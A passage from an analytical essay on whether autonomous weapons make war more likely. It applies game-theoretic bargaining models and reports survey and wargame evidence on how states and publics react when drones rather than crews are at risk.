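Deployments combine several kinds of cost. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) classifies them by whether the state has already incurred them and whether they depend on what it does next, which adds two kinds to the two Fearon identified. Instalment costs, such as the upkeep of a nuclear base abroad, fall due in the future whatever happens. The state has already incurred reducible costs but can offset them by carrying out its threat. For example, President Kennedy paid to move American families out of the naval base at Guantánamo during the Cuban Missile Crisis, which would have made a war less costly.

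The table applies Quek's categories to the defender's deployment. Shipping is a reducible cost because, if war comes, the defender does not recover the money but no longer has to pay to ship those forces.

| Kind of cost | When the state bears it | Crewed force | Autonomous force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now, whatever it does next | Work that reservists leave undone while they wait | Fuel and wear during the wait |
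| Instalment | Later, whatever it does next | Pay, food and rotation of troops | Guards, technicians and updates |
| Reducible | Now, but offset if it fights | Shipping soldiers, vehicles and supplies | Shipping machines, fuel and munitions |
| Tied hands | Later, only if it backs down | Shame of retreating or leaving deaths unanswered | Shame of retreating |

Removing crews reduces all four, but it reduces the sunk, instalment and tied-hands costs most. A larger share of what remains is reducible.

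Quek tested the four kinds of cost in December 2017 with 1,707 American adults recruited online. Each read that Country X had threatened war unless Country Z left a disputed territory. They then learned that the threat involved one of these costs, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 meant extremely costly. They rated how likely X was to carry out the threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

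| Kind of cost | No cost | Low cost (2) | High cost (10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Instalment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |

Low costs raised credibility only when they were reducible, meaning that the signalling state could recover them by fighting. In the other three experiments, credibility ratings were slightly lower with a low cost than with no cost, though the differences could be due to chance. Fearon had suggested that a half-hearted signal can reveal that a state is unwilling to send a bigger one. High costs clearly raised credibility when they were sunk or reducible, and somewhat less when they tied the state's hands. For instalment costs, the difference between the high cost and no cost was not statistically significant.

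This is encouraging for cheap autonomous deployments, since most of their cost is reducible. But Quek told participants that X would recover the whole cost if it fought, whereas a real defender would recover only part. Wording also affected the ratings. The average rating of the same costless threat ranged from 3.11 to 4.45 across the four experiments, so it is safer to compare costs within an experiment than between experiments. Participants also judged unnamed countries, with no information about their armies or past behaviour.

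### Leaving the response to machines

Autonomous weapons could also tie a government's hands in a way that crews cannot. A leader can break a public promise, but Slantchev's lecture notes describe a stronger tactic, in which a state removes its own option of backing down. A defender might place autonomous weapons along the border and set them to attack any army that crosses. The challenger would then have to consider what the weapons would do, even if it expected the defender's president to hesitate.

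The closest experimental evidence concerns nuclear weapons. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, asked British respondents to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030. In the baseline version, President Putin warned NATO not to attack Russian forces with missiles or strike aircraft, but did not mention nuclear weapons. Respondents then read a version in which he threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO did so. In one treatment Putin would decide whether to launch, and in the other an artificial intelligence system would launch automatically. Both treatments said that British and American intelligence had confirmed the order.

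The first study, in September 2023, surveyed 800 members of the public. Explicit threats, whether automated or left to Putin's decision, raised the share who thought nuclear use likely from 35% to 56% and lowered support for crossing Putin's line from 54% to 45%. Respondents put the chance of nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher when the threat was automated than when Putin would decide. Strong opposition to crossing the line was 20% with the automated threat and 11% when Putin would decide. Respondents also rated an accidental launch about 13 points more likely with automation.

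In that version, a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed this detail for a second study of about 1,060 people in February 2024, because a real system might allow someone to override it. The automated threat was still more credible, but its effect on willingness to cross the line was no longer statistically significant.

In October 2024, Schwartz and Horowitz repeated the experiment with 117 members of Parliament, who read both treatments in random order. The MPs put the chance of nuclear use at about 39% whether or not the threat was automated, compared with 34% for the vague warning. But they were about 9 points less likely to support crossing the line when the threat was automated. The researchers suggest that the MPs may have felt less certain about a system that nobody could bargain with, or may have thought that backing down would be easier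 to justify to voters. The MPs did not think accidents were significantly more likely with automation.

The results give some support to the idea that automation makes threats more effective, but the support is weaker among the people who would advise on a real response. Schwartz and Horowitz leave open whether the same is true of conventional weapons. The effect may be smaller for these, because a single nuclear launch would be a catastrophe, whereas automated border defences would commit a defender only to the first battle. If its machines lost, the defender could still decide to give up the province.

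The challenger would also have to believe that the machines were switched on and that nobody in the defender's capital would switch them off. In the experiments, intelligence agencies had already confirmed that the machines were on. In a real crisis, the defender would have to prove both points. It might do so by showing the challenger how the system worked, but that would also help the challenger defeat it.

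## Do autonomous weapons make it more tempting to strike first?

In Fearon's basic model, the challenger has the same chance of winning no matter who starts the war. That poorly describes forces that a surprise attack could destroy on the ground, such as parked aircraft or a warehouse full of drones. Later in the same article, Fearon lets the odds depend on who attacks first, so peace depends on how exposed the forces are as well as on how much war costs.

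### Why an even split may not hold

Fearon illustrates the problem with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but each would rather live in peace than face a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can convincingly promise not to shoot. In many other dealings people keep their word because the other side could punish them next time, but a gunslinger who has been killed can't do that.

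Let the challenger, A, win with probability p_f if it attacks first and p_s if the defender, B, attacks first. A settlement gives A a share *x* of the province and B the rest. It lasts only if neither side would gain from a surprise attack.

1. By attacking first, A would expect to get p_f − c_A, so it keeps the peace only if *x* is at least that much.
2. By attacking first, B would win with probability 1 − p_s and expect to get 1 − p_s − c_B. It keeps the peace only if *x* is no more than p_s + c_B.
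3. A share that satisfies both sides exists only if

p_f − p_s ≤ c_A + c_B

A peaceful settlement is possible when the first-strike advantage is no larger than the total cost of war. Suppose a state's chance of winning is 0.6 if it strikes first (p_f) and 0.4 if it strikes second (p_s), and war costs each side 0.15 of the value of what they are disputing. State A must then get a share of at least 0.45, and state B will allow it at most 0.55, so any share in between keeps the peace. With even odds and no first-strike advantage, the range would run from 0.35 to 0.65, so the advantage has removed two-thirds of it.

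Now suppose autonomous weapons cut each side's cost to 0.08 without changing the odds of winning. A needs at least 0.52 not to strike first, but B will allow A at most 0.48, so no settlement removes both sides' incentive to strike. Each would still do better with an even split, which gives it 0.5, than if both attacked at once, which gives it 0.42. But a side that struck first could expect 0.52, and each knows that the other has the same incentive.

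Lower war costs can narrow the bargaining range in Fearon's basic model but never close it. With a first-strike advantage of 0.2, however, the range closes once the two sides' costs total less than 0.2, which in the example takes a cut of just over a third in each side's cost.

The claim that drones favour the attacker can mean several things, and Fearon shows that only one of them can eliminate the bargaining range, the set of settlements both sides prefer to war. The range can disappear only if attacking first improves the chance of winning. If attacking is merely cheaper than defending, the range narrows but never disappears. If new weapons make both total victory and total defeat more likely, the range may widen, because states that care mostly about survival may find war less attractive.

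Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages often cause war by themselves. In July 1914 European leaders held extreme views about the benefits of striking first, but they had lived at peace with the same weapons until then, and concern about who would strike first became important only late in the crisis. He thinks first-strike advantages more likely make other causes of war worse by leaving fewer deals that both sides would accept.

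### Cheap forces that are hard to hit

Large numbers of cheap machines can be spread across many places. Suppose both sides replace aircraft on a few known airfields with hundreds of drones kept in barns, lorries and small boats. A surprise attack would then destroy a smaller share of the other side's weapons, and the odds might change to 0.54 and 0.46. The table compares this with other invented cases.

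| Forces | p_f | p_s | Cost to each side | A's share in a safe settlement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crewed, somewhat exposed | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.45 to 0.55 |
| Crewed, badly exposed | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.15 | None |
| Cheap, as exposed as the crewed force | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.08 | None |
| Cheap, dispersed on both sides | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.08 | 0.46 to 0.54 |
| Cheap, dispersed by the defender only | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.46 to 0.48 |

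Both dispersed cases have the same low costs as the third row, but they allow a settlement, so a planner has to judge cost and vulnerability together. In the last row, the defender disperses its machines and the challenger does not. The challenger gains less from attacking first but would still suffer badly from a first strike, so it must accept slightly less than half. The defender can therefore restore a safe settlement without the challenger's cooperation, and on better terms for itself.

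Dispersing the machines reduces the saving from storing them in the province beforehand. Twenty small sites would be harder to destroy than one large warehouse, but they would need more guards, more technicians and more permissions from the small state.

Hidden machines are also hard to count, so governments may act on mistaken odds. Suppose the true odds are those in the fourth row, but each side thinks its own surprise attack would win 60% of the time. A will insist on 0.52 and B will allow A only 0.48, so a settlement that is actually safe looks unsafe to both. Either side could correct the other's mistake by revealing where its drones are, but that would make the drones easier to hit. Fearon describes a similar difficulty before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. Japan knew that its army was better than Russia believed, but explaining how it planned to win could have spoiled the plan.

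### The attack on Russian air bases in June 2025

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked Russian military aircraft at several air bases, one of them in Siberia, more than 4,000 kilometres from the front. Its security service had smuggled small quadcopter drones into Russia and hidden them in wooden cabins, which lorries carried to places near the bases. The cabin roofs opened by remote control and the drones flew out. Ukraine said it used 117 drones and hit 41 aircraft. American officials estimated that the drones hit about 20 and destroyed about 10. The losses included Tu-95 and Tu-22M3 bombers, which Russia no longer builds. Even at a few thousand dollars each, the drones would have cost less than $1 million in total.

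The attack was mainly remotely operated. People directed the drones over Russian mobile networks, though Ukraine said that software took over when some of them lost the connection. The evidence about exposure also applies to autonomous weapons, because it depends on small machines reaching large aircraft parked in the open. The Russian authorities could not stop an autonomous version by shutting down the phone network, because it would not need one.

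The drones were cheap, hidden and hard to hit, while the bombers were few, costly and parked at known places. A crisis between two states that both depend on such aircraft would resemble the second row of the table. A state would gain much less from a drone attack on other drones hidden in lorries. The danger may therefore be greatest while states have cheap attack drones but still rely on expensive aircraft at large bases.

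The attack is weaker evidence about how wars start. Ukraine and Russia had already been fighting for more than three years, so it did not cause the war. Ukraine said the preparation took about a year and a half, far longer than most crises. Russia kept most of its bombers and launched another large missile and drone attack on Ukraine within a week. Destroying ten aircraft may also add little to the chance of winning a war, which Fearon's condition depends on. A defender that relied on a handful of radar planes to find its targets could lose much more in a similar raid.

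### Fear of being struck first

A state that would gain nothing from war may still strike first because it expects to be attacked. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether two calculating opponents could frighten each other into war in this way. In the chapter version in *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) imagines a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would be content for the burglar to leave. But each may think the other is about to fire, or that the other expects him to fire, which gives each a reason to shoot first.

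In Schelling's game, each side gets 1 if nobody attacks and 0 if both attack at once. If only one attacks, the attacker gets *h* and the victim gets −*h*. There is also a chance, *P*, that the other side will attack when it has no good reason to, through a mistake, a malfunction or madness. Waiting then brings an average of (1 − *P*) − *P* × *h*, and attacking brings (1 − *P*) × *h*. Waiting is better as long as

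*P* < 1 − *h*

In Schelling's own example, *h* is 0.5, so a state should wait unless it thinks an unprovoked attack is at least 50% likely. If autonomous weapons made surprise so effective that *h* rose to 0.9, the state should attack once it thought that chance was above 10%. Autonomous weapons could also raise *P*, because a software fault could start an attack that no government had chosen.

Schelling found that calculating players either both wait or both attack, although he had expected each side's fear to multiply the other's. If *P* is below the limit for both players, each can see that the other has no reason to attack in self-defence, so worrying about the other's worries gives neither a further reason to attack. Fearon reports that Powell also found no such spiral of fear between rational opponents.

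A spiral does appear when fear changes behaviour directly. In Schelling's second version, a householder and a burglar are both nervous, and each becomes more frightened, and so more likely to shoot, as the other does. As an invented example, suppose each side's chance of firing is 1% plus half of the other side's chance. Both chances settle at 2%. If each side adds nine-tenths of the other's chance, they settle at 10%. If each adds all of it, the chances keep climbing until somebody fires. Schelling regarded this as a theory of nerves, not reasoning. But software that raises its alert level whenever the enemy's rises would follow the same pattern, so its designers would have to make each response smaller than the move that caused it.

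Schelling also shows that a state can benefit from being worse at surprise. If *h* is 0.9 but a surprise attack by either side succeeds only half the time, the tolerable chance of an unprovoked attack rises from 10% to 55%. He compares the two sides to distrustful business partners who each keep a padlock on their shared vault. If one cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy him one. By the same logic, the defender might keep its attack drones well back from the border, or even help the challenger detect their approach.

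### When aggression invites aggression

Expecting an attack can make a state more aggressive or make it back down. In a game of chicken, where two drivers race towards each other, each has a reason to swerve if he thinks the other won't. *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2019) works out when each response occurs.

In their model, two states share a territory, and each can stay put or send forces to seize more of it. If only one sends forces, the other may give way or fight, and the state that moved first may have better odds in that fight. If both send forces, they fight and neither has that advantage. A state that sends forces also faces a penalty, such as sanctions or lost goodwill, and its opponent does not know how large that penalty is. Land is worth less to a state the more it already has, so losing some hurts more than gaining the same amount helps.

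Baliga and Sjöström find that each side's aggression encourages the other's when the cost of war is low and the first-mover advantage is large. Otherwise, expecting aggression makes a state hold back. The table applies the formulas from an earlier draft, Baliga and Sjöström (2017), to two equal states that each hold half the territory. It assumes that the value of a share of territory is the square root of that share, and it leaves out the private cost of making a challenge.

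| Cost of war | First mover's chance of winning | Gain from challenging if the other side also does | Gain from challenging if the other side stays put | Expecting a challenge makes a state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 90% | 0.40 | 0.29 | More aggressive |
| 0.05 | 60% | 0.10 | 0.23 | Less aggressive |
| 0.30 | 90% | 0.20 | 0.29 | Less aggressive |

In the first row, a state that stays put while its opponent moves loses almost everything, because it would have only a 10% chance of winning if it resisted. It does much better by moving too, and a clash costs little. In the second row, it can wait, because it would still have a 40% chance of winning. In the third row, a clash is so costly that a state expecting one would rather avoid it. With these values, no first-mover advantage could produce the pattern in the first row if war cost more than about 0.21. Machines that were cheap to lose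 and dangerous when they moved first would push two states towards the first row. Cheap machines that could survive an attack and fight back would leave them in the second.

The first row has the wrong kind of crisis, but not necessarily the most wars. In the 2017 draft, a larger first-mover advantage between two equal states never lowers the chance of war and often raises it. Lowering the cost of war raises the chance of war when the cost is very high, but below a certain cost, further cuts reduce the chance. The victim of a land grab becomes readier to fight, so the first mover can take less without resistance. For example, if the first mover would win 60% of the time, it can take 96% of the territory unopposed when war costs 0.20 but only 88% when war costs 0.05.

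Each state in this model starts by seizing land, which gives the other a chance to concede. Baliga and Sjöström note that if the states instead feared surprise attacks that led straight to war, a large first-mover advantage could make each side's aggression encourage the other's, even when war was very costly. Their earlier work suggests that when fear drives aggression, talks can restore trust, but a hostile message from an extremist group can set off a crisis.

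### When power shifts quickly

A state that keeps negotiating leaves the chance to strike first to its opponent. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, treats this as a sudden shift in power, and shows that the same mechanism can cause a preventive war, in which a state attacks a rival before the rival grows stronger. The rising state would like to avoid war by making concessions while it is weak. It can hand over everything it has today, but it cannot commit to further concessions once it is strong. If the shift is large and fast enough, no believable offer matches what the declining state could get by attacking now.

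Powell derives a simple condition for states that care almost as much about the future as the present. Let Δ (delta) be the rise in the rival's chance of winning between one round of bargaining and the next, and *d* the fraction of the prize that war destroys. War is certain if

Δ × (1 − *d*) > *d*

If war destroys 30% of the value at stake, a rival's chance of winning has to rise by more than 43 percentage points before a state is tempted to strike first. If war destroys only 16%, a rise of just over 19 points is enough. Less destructive war therefore makes states less tolerant of a rival's growth, as it did in Tarar's model of mobilisation.

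Drone production could cause shifts of that size. Suppose each side has 10,000 equally good drones and its chance of winning equals its share of the total. The challenger's factories will add 20,000 before the two sides can negotiate again, raising its chance from 50% to 75%. The defender does better to keep talking if war would destroy 30% of the province's value, but to attack first if war would destroy only 16%. The defender could keep the odds even by building 20,000 drones of its own. If the challenger's extra drones instead arrived in five equal batches, with a new round of bargaining after each, no batch would raise its chance by more than 9 points, too little to make attacking first worthwhile at either level of destruction.

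Autonomy could shorten the time it takes to turn factory output into military strength. A state that builds 20,000 remotely operated drones also has to find and train people to fly them, which gives its rival time to respond or negotiate. Autonomous weapons don't need pilots, so the rival would have less time. A share of the total is a crude measure of strength, though, since some stored drones may not work.

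Jamming is a second source of sudden shifts in power. A state whose drones can beat this year's defences may expect to lose that edge within months. By Powell's argument, this temporary advantage gives it a reason to strike before its rival catches up.

Powell also describes how the cost of staying armed can lead to war. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that paying for deterrence indefinitely might drive the United States either to war or to some form of dictatorship. He thought the country might then have to consider starting a war at the best moment. Machines could affect that choice. If a state holds half the province and spends 0.10 of the province's value on deterrence, peace is worth 0.40. An even-odds war that destroyed 30% of the value would be worth 0.35, assuming the winner could stop arming, so the state keeps the peace. If machines reduced the destruction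 to 16%, war would be worth 0.42, and the state would attack. If they also halved the cost of deterrence, peace would be worth 0.45, and the state would wait again. That saving would be hard to achieve if stocks needed constant replacement.

### Less warning, or less need to hurry

A crewed army takes days or weeks to get ready, and its opponent can usually see the call-up, the trains and the convoys. Technicians can ready stored machines much faster, and largely indoors, so the opponent loses that warning. But a defender with such machines can wait longer to mobilise, because it could be ready soon after the danger became clear.

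Both effects depend on the difference between the warning time a state gets and the time it needs. The numbers in the table are invented.

| Challenger's force | Defender's force | Days of warning | Days the defender needs | Days to spare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crewed | Crewed | 14 | 10 | 4 |
| Autonomous | Crewed | 2 | 10 | −8 |
| Crewed | Autonomous | 14 | 1 | 13 |
| Autonomous | Autonomous | 2 | 1 | 1 |

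The second row is the most dangerous. A crewed defender facing an autonomous challenger would have to mobilise eight days before it saw anything, in every crisis that might become serious, and the challenger could mistake each mobilisation for preparation to attack. In the third row, the defender has almost two weeks to negotiate. When both sides have autonomous forces, each can wait, but a one-day mistake uses up the whole margin.

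Speed and secrecy therefore have different effects. If both sides can get ready in a day and each can see the other preparing, neither has to move early. If the preparations are hidden, a defender that needs even a day to get ready is too slow, so it has to keep its machines permanently ready. For a defender across an ocean, this assumes that the machines are already in the province.

### Machine speed

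When both forces are ready, the time available for a decision depends on how fast the weapons react. Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, imagine two swarms deployed close together during a crisis. The software on each side has to respond to signs of an attack within a fraction of a second or risk losing the swarm. If the software misclassified a glint of sunlight as a rocket's flame, it might begin a battle that neither government had ordered.

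The evidence comes from algorithms outside warfare and from Cold War false alarms. In April 2011 two booksellers' pricing programs on Amazon reacted to each other and raised the price of a biology textbook to $23.7 million. In May 2010 high-speed trading programs contributed to a sudden collapse in American share prices, which stopped when automatic "circuit breakers" suspended trading. Stock exchanges can halt trading for everybody, but no authority can halt two hostile armies in the same way. During the Cold War, American and Soviet warning systems gave several false alarms of nuclear attack. People had between ten minutes and several hours to check them, and they found the errors.

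An army could build into its weapons the kind of sensible upper limits that the booksellers' programs lacked. But as Altmann and Sauer point out, it cannot test them against the enemy's real software before a war. The simplest safeguard is to ask a person, but that takes time that a swarm under attack may not have.

Altmann and Sauer also expect autonomous swarms to make deliberate surprise attacks more attractive, because they save soldiers' lives, cost little and can overwhelm a defence from many directions at once. They accept that a low price does not by itself make a state likelier to use a weapon, and that there is no danger of runaway escalation when only one side has such weapons. In Fearon's condition, the first two features lower the cost of war and the third raises p_f. But Altmann and Sauer also describe swarms as resilient, which would make a swarm a poor target for a first strike.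 The temptation to strike first therefore depends heavily on what the swarms would attack. Altmann and Sauer mention nuclear launchers, command systems, sensors and antennas, most of which are harder to scatter than drones. They argue that the possibility of such a strike would increase distrust between nuclear powers, even if the attacker had little confidence that it would work.

The political scientist Michael Horowitz is less certain about the direction of the effect. His 2019 article *When Speed Kills* analyses faster operations, reduced human control, and uncertainty about what the weapons will be able to do and how their programs work. According to NTI's *Risky Business*, he sees a potentially large risk to crisis stability from autonomy in conventional forces, because fighting at machine speed can bring quicker victory or defeat. Fear of a quick defeat is a reason to strike first,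 or to let software respond without human approval. In *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) add that autonomous systems can also give leaders more time in a crisis when militaries use them properly, for instance by reducing accidents and making nuclear operations more reliable.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) expects a state's confidence in its second-strike forces to largely determine which effect is stronger. These forces are the nuclear weapons that would survive an attack and could be used to retaliate. A confident state can accept a slower, more reliable system with people in charge, while a state that fears losing its weapons in the first minutes has more reason to automate its warning and response. He suggests that North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, may be more tempted to automate than the United States.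 He also thinks experience with the technology matters, because he expects the worst mistakes early on, when people trust a new system more than it deserves. He stresses that nobody yet has the evidence to test these claims.

Altmann and Sauer think that competition for speed will push people out of the decision, while Horowitz thinks that states with secure forces can resist this pressure. His argument fits Fearon's condition, because forces that survive a first strike reduce the gain from making one. But it concerns nuclear weapons, and missile submarines don't protect the aircraft and drones that a defender has placed in the disputed province. A government could therefore keep its nuclear decisions slow and careful and still feel pressure to automate its conventional forces. This separation may also fail in war because, Horowitz warns, some states run both through the same command systems,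 so an attack on one could endanger the other.

He also proposes an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modelled on the Cold War's Incidents at Sea Agreement, under which states would share information about the systems they deploy. Sharing this information could lower *P* in Schelling's game by making a malfunction easier to recognise. It would not remove the advantage of striking first against aircraft parked in the open, because that would still require shelters or more airfields.

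## Do people react differently when machines rather than crews are at risk?

The models discussed so far take the cost of losing a machine as given, and their results follow from a defender lowering its fighting cost by replacing its crews. But fighting cost includes political support, and a drone's price doesn't show how a president, a general or a voter will react to losing it. If they care little about the loss, their government can send machines where it would not send people, and it can also leave an attack on those machines unanswered. Researchers have tested both reactions with hypothetical crises, and a few real crises offer a check. Almost all of this evidence concerns remotely operated drones, so it applies to autonomous weapons only where the result depends on nobody being aboard.

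### When an opponent shoots down an aircraft

Lin-Greenberg (2022) ran seven wargames for *Wargame of Drones*, with 28 players who had military experience. Teams of three to five acted as planners at an American air headquarters while the United States supported an invented ally in a border dispute with its neighbour. The neighbour then shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over the ally's territory with a missile. Four teams read that the aircraft was an MQ-1 Predator drone, and the other three that it was an MC-12, a small crewed plane, and that all four people aboard had died. The scenario was otherwise identical, and each team had 30 minutes to write a plan.

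None of the four teams that lost a drone recommended an attack. They proposed steps such as a complaint at the United Nations, fighter escorts for later drone flights and a show of force near the border. All three teams that lost a crew planned strikes, and two of them also planned to send troops into Katunia to recover the bodies. One of the three teams meant to attack only forces that got in the way of the recovery.

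Seven games are too few for proper statistics, as Lin-Greenberg acknowledges, but the odds of getting this result by chance can be calculated. If three of the seven teams would have planned strikes whichever aircraft they lost, random assignment would have put exactly those three in the crewed group one time in 35. If the conditional plan doesn't count as retaliation, only two teams planned strikes, and chance would have put both in the crewed group one time in seven. The pattern is suggestive, and the players' discussions help to explain it.

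Teams that lost the Predator joked about it. One Army officer asked where to bury the survivors and said, "We are not going to war over a Predator." These teams still worried more than Lin-Greenberg had expected that doing nothing would make the United States look weak, and one threatened to use force if Katunia attacked again. Teams that lost the MC-12 talked about the crew and never mentioned the price of the plane. Both groups mostly discussed how to prevent further attacks and avoid a larger war, but the teams that had lost a crew sounded angrier.

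Using the Predator made restraint more likely, because it cost a little over $4 million, against $17 million for the MC-12, and players regarded it as old and mostly disposable. One officer said that losing an extremely sensitive aircraft could justify a strike or a special forces raid. An autonomous weapon might be this sensitive even if it were cheap, because its wreck could contain the software that chooses its targets. Lin-Greenberg also expects states to lose patience if an opponent keeps shooting down their drones, and to lose it sooner if they have few drones.

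Surveys allowed larger samples. For *Remote Controlled Restraint*, the doctoral dissertation on which the article is based, Lin-Greenberg (2019) surveyed 78 officers at two US Air Force colleges and 1,609 American adults about a similar crisis. In the scenario, a rival shot down either a Global Hawk drone or a U-2, a crewed spy plane, in international airspace. In the U-2 versions, the pilot died, was captured by the rival or was rescued by American forces. Respondents chose one of five responses: no action, a diplomatic protest, economic sanctions, a show of force or a limited airstrike on the missile site. In the table, a military response means a show of force or an airstrike, and the public's answers combine versions with a weak rival and a strong one.

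| What the rival's missile did | Officers: military response | Officers: airstrike | Public: military response | Public: airstrike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Killed the pilot | 81% | 57% | 47% | 27% |
| Led to the pilot's capture | 68% | 26% | 50% | 21% |
| Led to the pilot's rescue | 53% | 32% | 36% | 16% |
| Destroyed a drone | 37% | 21% | 20% | 8% |

Only about 20 officers read each version, so small differences in their columns mean little. The difference between responses to a lost drone and to a dead pilot is large in both groups. In the article's survey of 158 officers, Lin-Greenberg found that they, too, wanted milder responses after losing a drone.

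The third row matters most for the models. When the pilot came home safely, the public was still 16 percentage points more likely to want a military response than after the loss of a drone. That is more than half the gap between the responses to a pilot's death and to the loss of a drone. A planner who measured political cost by expected deaths would miss this difference. Lin-Greenberg suggests that firing at a crewed aircraft shows a willingness to kill, whether or not anybody dies. Political cost may therefore fall less than proportionally as fewer people are put at risk, then drop further when nobody is aboard.

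### Sending the aircraft in the first place

Lin-Greenberg also studied the decision to launch a mission. He told the same officers, and a separate sample of 303 American adults, that a rogue state was developing chemical weapons and that the United States planned to destroy the factory. Depending on the version, the plan used special forces, a crewed bomber or a drone. Every version gave a 50% chance that the enemy would attack the American force and a moderate chance of success. He asked respondents whether to launch the mission. He later asked the 1,609 adults whether they approved of such a plan, this time varying whether success was likely.

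| Force used | Officers who would launch | Public who would launch | Public approval, success unlikely | Public approval, success likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground forces | 8% | 61% | 16% | 53% |
| Crewed aircraft | 31% | 52% | 20% | 61% |
| Drone | 63% | 57% | 40% | 77% |

Officers were about twice as likely to launch with a drone as with a bomber, and many of those who refused the other missions cited the danger to American forces. In the smaller public survey, the type of force made no significant difference. Many respondents seem to have decided that the need to stop the chemical weapons outweighed everything else. In the larger survey, Lin-Greenberg found that approval was 16 to 20 points higher for drones than for crewed aircraft.

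A better chance of success raised approval much more, by 37 to 41 points depending on the force. More people approved of a ground raid that was likely to work than of a drone strike that was likely to fail. In the models' terms, the public cared about the probability of winning at least as much as about the cost of fighting. Ward and Musgrave found much the same when they asked Americans about defending South Korea. A government that bought machines whose loss mattered less but which were worse at the job might find that voters were less willing to support using them.

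Lin-Greenberg cites Walsh and Schulzke (2018) and earlier work by Kreps as evidence that Americans are more willing to support sending drones than crewed aircraft. He cites other studies that found the same preference among American presidents and national security officials.

The officers' preference also appeared in his wargame. Before the shootdown, the seven teams had to choose an aircraft to photograph a suspected terrorist training camp just across the Katunian border. Six teams sent only the Predator. One player said he did not want "a Gary Powers incident", a reference to the American pilot whom the Soviet Union shot down and imprisoned in 1960. The seventh team sent the crewed MC-12 along with the Predator because it thought Katunia would be less willing to shoot at a plane with people in it. That team was using its crew much as Schelling thought the West used its garrison in Berlin.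 Every team had to fly, so the game shows which aircraft the players preferred but not whether drones led them to fly more missions.

All of these respondents were American, but the challenger has a public too. The dissertation *Do Robots Lure Us to War?*, published by RAND, also measured Russians' support for a military intervention in a hypothetical scenario. Robotic technology had no significant effect on their support, and moral arguments affected opinion most. A non-significant result does not prove there is no effect, one scenario cannot represent every war, and Russians may not say what they think because their state punishes criticism of its army.

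If the contrast between Americans and Russians holds up, it changes who gains from automation. In the four force mixes worked out from Fearon's model, war became more likely when only the challenger's fighting cost fell and less likely when only the defender's did. A government whose public doesn't mind whether machines or soldiers fight gets little political relief from automating. A challenger with such a public would still save lives and perhaps money, but an elected defender would get more political relief. That would make the defender's promise easier to believe without making the challenger much bolder.

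### Shooting at somebody else's machine

The same indifference to machines makes people more willing to attack them. In another survey, Lin-Greenberg described an unresponsive enemy attack aircraft approaching a coalition base in the Middle East and asked what the strongest appropriate response would be. Among the 78 officers, 51% would shoot it down if it was a drone and 10% if it was a crewed jet. Among 303 members of the public, the figures were 36% and 9%.

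The wargame teams behaved similarly. Teams facing a crewed jet looked for innocent explanations, such as a broken radio or a defecting pilot, and planned to escort it out of the area. Teams facing a drone were quicker to see an attack and more willing to fire. One player whose team had faced the jet said afterwards that shooting down a drone would have been a "non-escalation". NATO governments acted much like these teams in 2025. They typically tried to shoot down Russian drones that entered their airspace, according to MIT News' *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*. When three Russian fighter jets entered Estonian airspace that September, NATO intercepted them without firing.

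Lin-Greenberg (2025) argues in *The Remote Revolution* that drones encourage governments to use force, but drone operations are less likely to grow into larger conflicts than similar operations with crews. His surveys are consistent with both claims, but they don't settle whether drones lead to more fighting overall, because that depends on every step from launch to response. The table treats the officers' answers as probabilities and multiplies them.

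| Step | Crewed aircraft | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| One side launches the mission | 31% | 63% |
| The other side shoots the aircraft down | 10% | 51% |
| The first side responds with force or a show of force | 81% | 37% |
| All three happen | About 2.5% | About 12% |

Officers were less than half as likely to respond militarily to the loss of a drone as to the loss of a crewed aircraft. But they were twice as likely to launch a drone and five times as likely to shoot one down, so the full sequence of launch, shootdown and military response is more than four times as likely with drones. Based on the public's answers, it is nearly twice as likely. If only airstrikes count as a military response, the officers' answers give the full sequence a probability of about 7% with drones and 2% with crewed aircraft.

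These percentages are not a forecast, because the three surveys describe different missions and the calculation assumes that the other side thinks like American officers and that the pilot of a crewed aircraft always dies. It also leaves out how bad each clash would be. But it shows that clashes can become more frequent even when each loss is met with restraint. Lin-Greenberg accepts something close to this. MIT News reports his concern about "moral hazard", meaning that leaders who see drones as cheap may start more confrontations. The United Nations' disarmament research institute, UNIDIR (2023), likewise warns that armed drones may lower the political threshold for using force by making it seem less risky, and that their use could worsen or even cause crises.

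Some of the officers' readiness to shoot came from how drones fly rather than how people value them. An Air Force fighter pilot on one team pointed out that warning shots have little effect when nobody is aboard to see them, so his team planned to go straight from interception to shooting. A remote operator may still notice the interceptor on a camera and turn back. An autonomous aircraft would turn back only if its designers had programmed it to recognise a warning. Otherwise, its opponent would have one fewer step to take before destroying it.

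### A wargame with autonomous systems on every side

Nobody played Katunia in Lin-Greenberg's games, so the games show how planners first respond but not what happens next. The conflict continues past the first response in the wargame behind *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Wong and colleagues at RAND. In its scenario, the United States, Japan and South Korea tried to balance the power of a dominant China. All of them had autonomous systems, as Wong explains in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020).

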